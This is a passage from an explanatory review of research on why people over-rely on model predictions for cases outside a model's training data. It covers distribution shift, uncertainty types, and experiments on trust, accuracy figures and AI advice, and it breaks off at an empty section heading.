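# Human over-reliance on model predictions outside the training data, and how communicated uncertainty changes decisions

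## What it means to rely on a model outside its training data

A predictive model uses patterns learned from past cases to estimate something unknown about a new case, such as the rent a flat will fetch or the chance that a patient has an infection. Many organisations use such models as decision aids, and a person decides what to do with each prediction. That person's judgment matters most when the new case is unlike the ones the model learned from. Most models still return a prediction, in the same format and with the same apparent precision as usual, but it may be badly wrong. Researchers study why people follow such predictions anyway, and whether information about the model's uncertainty changes their decisions.

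A model's training distribution is the range and mix of cases that developers used to fit it. A new case is in-distribution if it follows that distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, illustrate the difference with software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. If the training records cover only older defendants, a young defendant is an OOD case. The same person could be in-distribution for a model trained on different records. When the cases a model is used on differ as a group from those it was trained on, statisticians call the change distribution shift.

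A good accuracy score offers little protection when a model is used outside its training data. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, explain why. A learning algorithm searches a family of candidate formulas for the one with the smallest average error on the available examples. That average is a guide only to the error on new cases from the same population. Developers usually test the model on a random part of the data that they set aside, but that part comes from the same population too. The accuracy figure in a product brochure therefore usually applies to in-distribution cases.

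### A rent model that runs out of data

Suppose a letting agency has records of 500 flats, spread evenly between 30 and 120 square metres. An analyst fits a straight line and gets a monthly rent of 400 plus 15 per square metre. The actual rent is within 200 of the line for 95 per cent of the flats, so the agency's software prints each prediction with a range of plus or minus 200. The model works well for flats like these. For example, it predicts a rent of 1,600 for a flat of 80 square metres, with a range from 1,400 to 1,800.

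Now an owner asks about a flat of 250 square metres. The formula gives 400 + 15 × 250 = 4,150, and the software shows a range from 3,950 to 4,350. But in this city, each square metre above 120 adds only 6 to the rent. A flat of 120 square metres rents for 2,200 and the other 130 square metres add 780, so the going rate is 2,980. The prediction is 1,170 too high, almost six times the software's margin of 200.

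Nothing on the screen shows this. The agency's records would not show it quickly either, because if one flat in 500 is this large, the ranges still contain the true rent for about 95 per cent of all flats, a share known as their coverage. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes coverage averaged over all cases from coverage for one kind of case. The average can be right even when coverage for very large flats is close to zero.

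Checking more closely how well the line fits the familiar flats would not have helped. In an example from *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024), a straight line fits two data sets almost equally well, with a typical error of 0.31 on the first and 0.30 on the second. Beyond the range of the data, the line stays accurate for the first, where the true relation is a line, but its predictions are misleading for the second, where the true relation bends.

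### New inputs or a new rule

The relation between size and rent in the example never changed. Each extra metre had always added less rent in large flats, but the agency had no large flats in its records. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means that the distribution of the inputs, P(X), changes while the probability of each outcome given the inputs, P(Y | X), stays the same.

Under concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes. If the city caps rents next year and the rent on an 80-square-metre flat drops from 1,600 to 1,300, the model will be wrong about the kind of flat it used to predict best. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of two newspapers that may receive the same mix of articles but differ in what counts as local news because they are in different places. A shift can also start with the outcome, as when a disease becomes more common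 but looks the same in each patient who has it. Dockès and colleagues count this among the easier cases, because anyone who knows the new frequency can correct the model's probabilities with Bayes' rule without changing the rest of the model.

Covariate shift is the easier of the two main kinds of shift to notice, because inputs are visible immediately while outcomes often take months to arrive. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* (Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues, 2026) compared three large collections of intensive-care records, one Swiss and two American, on 48 patient measurements. Between any two collections, 18 to 29 of the measurements differed significantly on all four summary statistics. With more than 200,000 stays in the data, even trivial differences can be statistically significant. The two American collections had the most significant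 differences between them, but only seven measurements differed by a medium or large amount. The shift still clearly affected predictions. A neural network trained on one of the American collections to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, scored 0.676 on Swiss patients, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same type of network scored 0.748 when trained on Swiss records.

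Comparing new inputs with old ones won't reveal concept shift, a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that such a shift is in general undetectable until someone collects new outcomes. Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a case at the University of Michigan Hospital, which used a sepsis alert from the company Epic Systems. The coronavirus pandemic changed both who was in the hospital and the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. The alert began to fire without good cause, and the hospital switched it off in April 2020.

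Where old and new inputs do not overlap, analysts cannot distinguish a changed rule from a mere change in inputs. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the existing measure of a changed rule is ill-defined in this case. The agency has no flats above 120 square metres, so it cannot use its records to determine whether large flats follow the old rule or another one. Common corrections also fail without overlap. Analysts can give extra weight to the rare training cases that resemble the new ones, but Dockès and colleagues stress that this requires having such cases. They also warn against assuming that simpler models are safer, because a straight line may fit only one part of the input range, while a more flexible curve would have followed the bend.

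### What the usual range leaves out

The range stayed narrow because it measures only one of the two kinds of uncertainty that Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance variation in the outcome, as with a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and their example is not knowing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure of that as of the coin, but a dictionary settles it. In the rent example, two flats of 80 square metres rent for different amounts because of the view or the state of the kitchen, which the model does not record. The range measures this variation, which is aleatoric for this model, though a model with more inputs could explain part of it. The range leaves out the epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing what happens to rents above 120 square metres.

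The standard formula for a straight line shows how little of the second kind gets into the range. According to Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page of course notes, the range extends on either side of the prediction by

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where s is the typical distance of the known rents from the line, n is the number of flats, x is the size of the new flat, x̄ is the average size, and t is a multiplier close to 2 that sets the 95 per cent level. The 1 under the root stands for the variation between similar flats. The other two terms stand for doubt about where exactly the line runs, and the last one grows as the new flat moves away from the average. It does not grow by much. For the agency's 500 flats, the range at 250 square metres widens from plus or minus 200 to about plus or minus 209. No term covers the possibility that the relation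 is not a line at all, and Penn State accordingly limits the formula to inputs within the scope of the model.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman call that missing piece model uncertainty and observe that analysts normally ignore it because it is hard to quantify. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, had already described the result in business and economic forecasting, where ranges tend to be too narrow, partly because forecasters calculate them as if the fitted model were true. More recently, *Engression* (2023) proposed a method designed for extrapolation and compared it with several others on three data sets. For most of the methods, the 95 per cent ranges contained about 95 per cent of the training cases. Outside the training range, only the new method kept good coverage, and coverage for three others fell well below 95 per cent. The comparison may favour the new method, since it comes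 from the paper that introduced it, but the relevant finding here is that the ordinary ranges failed.

Models that choose between labels usually assign a percentage to each one. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) quotes an earlier finding that the spread of those percentages reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty. But the paper also cites a comparison in which measures meant for aleatoric uncertainty detected OOD cases better than measures meant for epistemic uncertainty, so a measure's name is a poor guide to what it will detect.

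*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from, although textbooks often define this uncertainty as the part that more data removes. In the proof, every training case comes from one region, where outcomes are fair coin flips. A hidden switch determines the outcome in a second region and has no effect in the first. The outcome in the second region remains a fifty-fifty guess however many cases an analyst gathers from the first, but a single observation from the second resolves it. The construction is deliberately extreme. If a small share of the training cases comes from the second region, more data reduces the uncertainty, but the number of cases needed is inversely proportional to that share.

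The agency would learn nothing about the slope above 120 square metres from another 10,000 flats below that size. The extra data would even narrow the calculated range at 250 square metres, from 209 back to about 200, although the prediction there would still be 1,170 too high.

### Trust, reliance and two ways to go wrong

A model's confidence is the stated or implied probability that its prediction is correct. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches the share of predictions that turn out correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 in 100 of the predictions it makes with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Like coverage, calibration is an average over a set of cases, and good calibration on familiar cases is no evidence of good calibration on unfamiliar ones.

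People's reliance on a model can differ from their trust in it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. A letting agent may say in a survey that she distrusts the software and still copy its figures because she has thirty flats to price before lunch.

Over-reliance means following a wrong prediction when one's own judgement or a check would have done better, and under-reliance means rejecting a right prediction when following it would have done better. A prediction of a quantity such as rent counts as right if it is close enough for the decision at hand.

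| | The prediction is right | The prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance, if own judgement or a check would have done better |
| **The person rejects it** | Under-reliance, if following it would have done better | Appropriate rejection |

Liu and colleagues use a similar table but call the two errors overtrust and undertrust, although they measure behaviour, namely whether people agree with the prediction. They also leave out the conditions in the cells, which matter because an agent who would have guessed 4,500 for the large flat, and who had nobody to ask, lost nothing by following the model. Raees and Papangelis raise the related difficulty that a person may have settled on the same wrong answer before seeing the prediction. If researchers simply count how often people follow wrong predictions, they will classify that person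 as over-reliant even though the prediction didn't change their answer. Some newer studies therefore record a first answer before showing the prediction.

### Why the boundary is harder to see with chatbots

A user of the rent model could have seen that the input was outside the training data by comparing 250 with 120. Chatbot users have no such number to check, and they generally do not know what was in the enormous body of text the language model learned from. Someone who asks about tenancy law in a small country cannot tell whether that text included thousands of pages on the subject or almost none. The law may also have changed since training ended, so that the same question now has a different right answer. This is concept shift, and the wording of the reply may not reveal it.

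A chatbot's skill is also uneven across tasks, so one good answer is weak evidence about the next. People reasonably assume that a human adviser who explains a lease clause well can also work out the notice period in it. A chatbot may explain the clause well but get the notice period wrong, in equally fluent prose. Users also can't safely rely on their own sense of which questions are much the same. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce a scathing film review that a text classifier correctly labelled negative. After one word was changed from "this" to "that", the classifier labelled it positive. Researchers build such examples on purpose, and a classifier is much simpler than a chatbot, but the example shows that a model can treat two texts very differently when a reader would call them the same.

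*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) argues that the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not hold when a language model works interactively. If a user asks for a fair rent without naming the city, further training would not remove the uncertainty, but the chatbot could remove it by asking which city.

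## Working out why users trust a model too far

Users can follow the same wrong prediction for different reasons. A letting agent might accept the software's rent for the 250-square-metre flat because the software has done well on small flats, because the brochure quotes a high accuracy, because its figures usually match her own, or simply because she has no figure of her own for this flat. A change to the software that addresses one reason may not affect another, so a designer needs to know which one applies. Experimenters have tried to separate these reasons, often by keeping the model's predictions the same and varying something else.

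### Generalising from one task to another

People often expect a chatbot that does one task well to do related tasks well too, as they would with a human adviser. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this kind of inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* and named it the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing how f answered another question, x′.

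In their online survey, respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers used BERT, a small language model, to find pairs more likely to change people's minds.

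The revisions were fairly predictable. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, BERT scored 0.81 at predicting which pairs would cause a revision, while a rule based only on whether the first answer was right scored 0.60. BERT predicted a 46 per cent chance of a revision after a wrong answer and a 32 per cent chance after a right one, which suggests that people react more to failure than to success.

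Language models often break the patterns that people expect. Meta's Llama-2 correctly answered an economics question about spending and saving but then got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also kept track of football players who swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical problem. In both cases, seeing the correct answer had led respondents to raise their estimate of the chance that the model would get the other question right.

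As a result, a better model can do worse in practice. A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of questions, but users choose what to ask, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues write the share of correct answers in use as

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

where t is 1 if the model's answer to question x is correct and 0 if not, and h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions that are x. A better model gets more of the t values right, but it may also change h.

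Vafa and colleagues compare two models. The first answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who has noticed the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. With the second model, the same user sees correct answers in arithmetic and advanced calculus and assumes that it can do all of mathematics. If a third of the questions are then about single-variable calculus, a third of the answers will be wrong, so the more capable model gives more wrong answers. Vafa and colleagues prove that this reversal is possible for any two models where one correctly answers every question the other does, unless a model gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof shows only that some pattern of use would produce the reversal, not that people use models that way.

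To estimate how people's expectations compare with real performance, they scored eight models with the formula

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here b is the person's belief that the answer will be right, y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α is the weight on wrong answers. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right one does good, the user should use the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50 per cent when α is 1 and 99 per cent when α is 99. At the 50 per cent threshold, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569. At 99 per cent it had the worst, 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca had the best, 0.392. The differences at 99 per cent are small, and the beliefs came from BERT's predictions, not from people deciding when to use each model. All eight models are also several generations old. The general point, that users can be too confident in a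 more capable model, is better supported than the ranking.

### Expecting a model to choose as the user would

A related error concerns tasks with no single right answer, where the model has to choose on the user's behalf. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a January 2025 experiment with 300 people in the United States. Participants made nine choices about money, such as how much to bet or how much to give to a stranger. They then predicted the average choice that GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, would make for a human user, and earned a bonus for predictions within 10 per cent.

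Participants' predictions of the model's choices were closer to their own choices than to the model's. Out of 100 tokens, participants gave an average of 27 to a stranger and predicted that the model would give 32, but it gave 49. In a game where two players can cooperate or defect, 57 per cent of participants cooperated. They expected the model to cooperate 51 per cent of the time, but it did so 10 per cent of the time. All nine problems followed this pattern, which the researchers call anthropomorphic projection.

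Participants also expected the model to share their tastes, which the researchers call self-projection. In a version with 300 tokens, for every 10 more tokens a participant gave away, they predicted that the model would give about 4 more. To check whether participants were simply repeating their earlier answers, the researchers included a 200-token version that nobody had played, and generous participants still predicted a more generous model. The researchers found no evidence that people with more experience of AI predicted better.

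In a follow-up, 300 new participants predicted other people's choices instead. They projected their own tastes about as strongly, but their average predictions were much more accurate. Projection is a reasonable shortcut for predicting other people, because they are on average similar to the person predicting, but it fails with a system that chooses differently.

He and colleagues also show mathematically that improving a model can harm a user who underestimates its errors. Suppose a user's own quick choice is typically off by 10, and the user believes the model's error is half what it is. If the error is 21, the user believes it is 10.5 and makes the choice alone. If developers reduce the error to 19, the user believes it is 9.5 and hands the choice to the model, unless studying the problem properly takes little effort. The typical error then rises from 10 to 19.

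Failures on easy tasks might warn people that a model's abilities differ from a person's. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this at Microsoft Research in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. Some saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams, and others on the most complex. Participants then bid for chances to use the tool themselves, earning 50 cents for each success.

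More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. Two earlier studies cited by Anthis and colleagues had found that people rate a model as less accurate after errors on easy cases. The new experiment showed the diagrams in order of difficulty, so participants may have learned the pattern quickly and had no reason to find it alarming.

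The bids also varied little with the number of errors. If the tool had kept the success rate from the demonstration, each try would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. The value fell by 20 cents, but the bids fell by only 6 cents. Some caution about the better tool makes sense, because participants had to write their own instructions for it and may have disliked the risk of losing money.

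### Treating an accuracy figure as a fact about the model

Users who have not yet seen a model's predictions often have little besides its advertised accuracy to judge it by, and that figure usually applies only to cases like those in its training data. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) measured how much the figure alone affects trust. They asked 1,994 people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then switch.

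Some people read that the model had been right on 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of cases in an earlier test, while others received no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions, but those who read 90 or 95 per cent followed the model more often than the rest. Halfway through the 40 cases, everyone learned that the model had been right 80 per cent of the time so far. The earlier figure had a much smaller effect after that, explaining 1.4 per cent of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, compared with about 6 per cent before the feedback. A bonus of 10 cents per correct prediction made no detectable difference.

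Two further experiments varied the accuracy that people observed. When the model had been right only 55 per cent of the time, it no longer made a detectable difference whether its advertised accuracy was 60 or 90 per cent. When the researchers widened the gap to 50 versus 90 per cent, the advertised figure mattered again, even for people who had seen the model do badly. Observed results therefore weaken the effect of the advertised figure but do not fully remove it.

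It was reasonable for people to use the figure before they had seen any results. The experiment never varied the kind of cases behind the figure, so it can't show whether people would have discounted one from an unsuitable test. Kennedy and colleagues came closer to testing this. In their experiment, which Yin and colleagues describe, people saw pairs of models for predicting whether an offender would reoffend and said which they preferred. People paid most attention to the amount of training data, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy, and less often considered whether the training data were relevant. In the rent example, someone who chose this way would prefer a model trained on 10,000 small flats to one trained on 500 flats of all sizes, even for pricing a very large flat.

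In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that familiar analogies can help people understand an AI system's stated accuracy, but that understanding it better does not necessarily lead people to rely on the system better.

### Judging a model by whether it agrees

Many users learn only years later, or never, whether a prediction was right. A college does not find out how a rejected applicant would have done, and a long-term investment takes years to show a result. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people in this position judge a model partly by how often it agrees with them.

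Their first experiment also used speed dating. In a pilot study, they identified 20 cases where people felt confident and at least 80 per cent gave the same answer. The majority was right on 14 of these and wrong on 6. The researchers then set up three models that agreed with the majority on 40, 70 or 100 per cent of the cases. Each model was right on 14 cases. The model that always agreed with the majority made the same six mistakes. The one that agreed least was right on all six cases that the majority got wrong, but wrong on six that the majority got right.

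After these 20 cases, the 301 participants moved on to ten harder ones, where the three models made identical predictions. Participants who had seen the most agreement switched to the model's answer significantly more often than those who had seen the least. They also rated their model as more accurate and more competent. They followed it more both when it was right and when it was wrong.

This habit can mislead people in two ways. Users put the least trust in the model that agreed with them least, although it could have corrected their most confident mistakes. They also came to trust the model that agreed with them most because of cases where they already felt sure, and then relied on it in cases where they did not. The letting agent may be in the same position if she checks the software's rents for ordinary flats against her own sense of the market. Even if the two agree, she learns little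 about how well the software prices a flat of 250 square metres, a size that may be unfamiliar to her and rare in the software's training data.

The effect was easy to remove in the laboratory. In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50 or 80 per cent of them. Participants then relied on the model according to that accuracy, and how often they had agreed with it earlier no longer had a significant effect. A designer who suspects this cause can therefore show users the model's real results, but those results have to come from cases like the ones where users need help, or the accuracy figure will mislead them again.

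### Having an answer within reach

Having a prediction available may also change whether people feel able to answer a question. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also see advice from the language model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had picked questions that this model almost always got wrong.

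In every experiment, access to the advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers. The researchers also counted blanks and random typing as "I don't know." In experiments 2 to 4, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining to answer.

| Experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues | "Don't know" without payment: no AI → AI | "Don't know" with payment: no AI → AI |
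|---|---|---|
| 1a: live advice on request | 36% → 6% | not tested |
| 1b: stored advice on request | 44% → 3% | not tested |
| 2: as 1b, with a question about confidence | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3: as 1b, with a payment reminder at every question | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| 4: as 3, but advice appears automatically | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

In the unpaid groups of experiments 2 to 4, participants without AI got 27.5 per cent of the questions right, and those with AI got 9.2 per cent. So besides prompting wrong answers from people who would otherwise have given none, the advice must have led some people to give the model's wrong answer instead of the right one. Average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a scale from 0 to 100 in the experiment that measured it.

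Payment raised the share of right answers among people with AI advice from 10 to 17 per cent in experiment 2, from 11 to 16 in experiment 3 and from 7 to 14 in experiment 4. Where the advice was optional, payment also led people to ask for it less often. Even when paid, people with AI advice answered "don't know" far less often than people without it. None of the three experiments supported the researchers' prediction that AI would weaken the effect of payment on how often people answered "don't know".

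Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough, but the confidence ratings are also consistent with another explanation. When gains and losses are equal, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above one half. Paid participants with AI advice had an average confidence of 74, so answering made sense given what they believed. Their threshold may not have moved at all, and they may instead have trusted the advice too much. The paper leaves the mechanism open, but the distinction matters to designers because a higher penalty for wrong answers does little to deter someone who feels sure of being right.

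The experiments tested the effect of wrong advice, not of distribution shift. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the questions may well have been outside what the model had learned. But they included no comparison with familiar questions on which the model did well, and no participant first saw a run of good answers that could build trust. Participants also had no information about the model's accuracy, so someone who had found chatbots reliable elsewhere had some reason to expect help. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they often answered the others correctly, so stronger models would have done less harm here. It remains untested whether people give up saying "I don't know" to the same extent when advice is usually right.

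### Checking less as trust builds up

Human-factors researchers described similar behaviour long before chatbots. They call over-reliance on automated aids "automation bias" and the drop in scrutiny as trust grows "complacency". Automation bias can lead to commission errors, in which a person accepts a recommendation despite evidence against it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people made fewer of these errors when they were accountable for accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues compare this finding with the effect of payments in their own study, but they did not record whether participants checked the advice elsewhere, so they cannot tell whether payment made people more vigilant.

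Complacency is a particular concern when a model is used outside its training data, because it develops while the model is performing well. A letting agent who compares the software's first 50 rents with recent lettings and finds nothing wrong has good reason to check fewer of the next 300. If the first very large flat comes up after that, she will have nearly stopped checking. Unlike someone who trusts a brochure, she has real evidence that the software works, but all of it comes from smaller flats. A designer can look for complacency in usage records by checking whether users open supporting evidence less often over time.

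### Whether statistical training protects people

Understanding how models learn should make people less likely to accept a model's mistakes. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) tested 175 adults on mathematics, logic and machine learning, then had them use real models to help tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and judge which of two photographs showed the larger crowd.

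Wrong advice made people much less accurate. On questions the model got wrong, people without advice were right 58 per cent of the time for animals and 71 per cent for crowds. With the model's wrong advice, accuracy fell to about 22 and 35 per cent. Correct advice raised accuracy to about 90 per cent on both tasks.

This result depends on the mix of questions, which the researchers had chosen so that half of the advice was wrong. On that mix, people with advice were right on about 56 per cent of the animal questions, slightly fewer than the 59 per cent they managed alone. If the model had been right on 80 per cent of the questions and people had followed it just as readily, they would have been right on about 77 per cent. The same willingness to follow advice therefore helps when the cases suit the model and hurts when too few of them do.

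Knowledge partly protected participants against wrong advice. All five knowledge groups did worse when the advice was wrong, but the 19 people who knew most about both mathematics and machine learning did significantly better than three of the other four groups. In this top group, the drop was statistically significant only when participants had to watch explanatory videos, but a group this small could easily hide a real drop. Mathematics seemed to matter at least as much as machine learning. Among people with moderate knowledge of machine learning, those who were good at mathematics resisted wrong advice better after the videos.

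Asking users to rate their own expertise would be a poor way to identify those who are protected from over-reliance. The group with the least machine-learning knowledge had more self-described experts than either of the other two groups, although it was also the largest.

The videos explained the model's design, its training data, its past performance and its output on the question at hand. People who watched the one about training data agreed more with wrong advice on ordinary-looking questions. This is surprising for the crowd task, where viewers could in principle have noticed that the model had learned from one collection of photographs while most of the questions came from others, such as pictures of Venetian squares and of much denser crowds. But Suresh and colleagues combined the two tasks in this analysis, and some participants had chosen whether to watch, so the result does not prove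 that information about training data makes people more trusting. It still gives designers little reason to expect that describing the data will make users more cautious.

Even a plain sign of doubt had mixed effects. On some animal questions, the video showed the model giving very low and nearly equal probabilities to both animals. After watching the video, people who were good at mathematics tended to reject the wrong advice more often, while the others tended to accept it more often. Most of these differences were not statistically significant.

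The same participants saw past accuracies between 72 and 93 per cent for the different sets of questions, and these figures did not affect how often they followed the advice. That seems to conflict with the speed-dating experiment, although that experiment's figures covered a wider range and appeared with every prediction.

### Evidence that people trust models too little

Other research has found that people can also trust algorithms too little. Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it predicts better than humans do, an effect known as algorithm aversion. People also distrusted software that recommended jokes, even when it was better than humans at predicting what they would find funny. Yet Logg and colleagues found that people trusted predictions about music and romance more when they believed an algorithm had made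 them rather than a human expert. Yin and colleagues, who review these studies, note that this preference was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's prediction and their own.

The findings differ partly because some participants saw the model's mistakes and others did not. Algorithm aversion, as Dietvorst describes it, begins when people see an algorithm make a mistake. Participants in Lu and Yin's first experiment, and those who answered the film questions, never learned which predictions were wrong. When a model starts making predictions outside its training data, its users may not learn which ones are wrong for months, until the outcomes are known. They may then distrust the model even on the cases it handles well.

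People also tend to give advice too little weight once they have an opinion. Bonaccio and Dalal's review, which Marcoccia and colleagues cite, found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, even when averaging the two estimates would be more accurate. This can protect them from a bad prediction. If the letting agent's own estimate for the large flat is 3,000 and the software predicts 4,150, moving a third of the way takes her to about 3,380, which is 400 above the going rate of 2,980 instead of 1,170 above it. An agent with no estimate of her own lacks this protection. But lacking an estimate cannot fully explain over-reliance, because some participants in the film experiments evidently gave up answers that would have been right.

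People's stated dislike of AI is also a poor guide to how much it influences them. *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* (Verdickt, 2024) reports that investors prefer human expertise for stock market predictions. But in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), a chatbot changed how people chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. The share who chose the better fund rose by over 20 percentage points when the chatbot promoted it, and fell by almost 30 points when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Human advisers who earned money for persuading people had significantly less influence. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice. Users who say they would prefer a human adviser may therefore still accept the software's mistakes.

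## Finding out whether people catch errors on unfamiliar cases

Organisations often count on the person using a model to catch its mistakes. If the software misprices the 250-square-metre flat, they expect the letting agent to notice. Most experiments on decision aids can't show whether she would, because they test only in-distribution cases, which Liu and colleagues call a best-case scenario for the model. In such experiments, people with a model's help usually do better than people alone, but seldom better than the model alone. Liu and colleagues expected people to contribute more on out-of-distribution (OOD) cases, where the model may apply patterns that no longer hold.

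### Young defendants and short biographies

Liu and colleagues tested this with three tasks. In the first, people predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court, using US Department of Justice data on 40,551 defendants. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, using 7,214 records from the COMPAS dataset. In the third, they read a short online biography and decided whether the person was a physician, surgeon, psychologist, teacher or professor.

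The researchers created unfamiliar cases by leaving some records out of the training data. The pretrial model was trained only on defendants aged 25 or over and the COMPAS model only on those aged 26 or over, so younger defendants were OOD for both. The profession model was trained on biographies of at least 281 characters, so shorter ones were OOD. The researchers chose these splits partly because the models did much worse on the cases left out. They tried splitting by gender too, but rejected it because it barely changed the models' accuracy. The experiment therefore shows how people cope when accuracy drops substantially, but it doesn't measure how common such drops are.

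Each task had 1,296 participants, all online workers in the United States. Each person judged ten familiar and ten OOD cases, and the interface did not mark which were which. There were six groups of 216 participants. One group had no help from the model. Two groups saw its predictions and explanations for a few practice cases, then judged the 20 test cases without them. The other three groups saw the predictions and explanations during both practice and the test.

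The table shows how often the no-help group and the model gave the right answer.

| Task | Familiar cases: people alone | Familiar cases: model alone | OOD cases: people alone | OOD cases: model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The accuracy gap between people and the model was smaller on OOD cases in all three tasks, but not always because people did better. In the pretrial task, people were 5 points less accurate on young defendants than on older ones, and the gap narrowed only because the model's accuracy fell by more than 13 points. In the profession task, the model's accuracy fell by 7.5 points on short biographies, while people's rose by almost 5.

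No group significantly beat the model in any task, with or without help. All six groups were significantly less accurate than the model on familiar cases and on short biographies. On young defendants, a few groups were slightly more accurate than the model, but never significantly. The model itself was only 55 per cent accurate in the pretrial task, where guessing would have scored 50.

### Disagreeing with an error without noticing it

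In the pretrial task, people over-relied on the model less when the defendant was young, agreeing with its wrong predictions significantly less often in all six groups. The same was true of three groups in the COMPAS task. In the profession task, people agreed with wrong predictions about equally often for short and long biographies, except in the no-help group.

Liu and colleagues take the recidivism results as a sign that people may be better at spotting a model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases. The study's no-help group casts doubt on this. In the pretrial task, that group's judgements also matched the model's wrong predictions less often for young defendants, but these participants never saw the predictions, so they can't have noticed the errors.

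If people scrutinise predictions more on unfamiliar cases, agreement with the model should fall more on those cases among people who see predictions than among people who don't. The COMPAS results do not show this. Overall agreement was significantly lower for young defendants in all three groups that judged the test cases without seeing predictions, but in only one of the three groups that saw them. This is weak evidence that the groups differed, since a result can narrowly miss significance, but it does not suggest that people scrutinised the predictions more.

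People can accept a smaller share of a model's wrong predictions on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones and still follow more wrong predictions overall, because the model makes more errors. In the pretrial task, the model was wrong on about 32 of every 100 familiar defendants and 45 of every 100 young ones. Suppose people accept 75 per cent of the wrong predictions about familiar defendants and 65 per cent of those about young ones. They then accept about 24 errors per 100 familiar cases and 29 per 100 young ones.

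Displaying the predictions made people agree with wrong ones more often. On short biographies in the profession task, all three groups that saw predictions during the test agreed with wrong ones significantly more than the groups that did not. For young defendants in the pretrial task, every group that saw predictions agreed with wrong ones more than the no-help group did. Seeing predictions still made people more accurate overall in the profession task, because the model was right much more often than they were. In the two recidivism tasks, no form of help significantly changed accuracy.

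### Letting people experiment with the model

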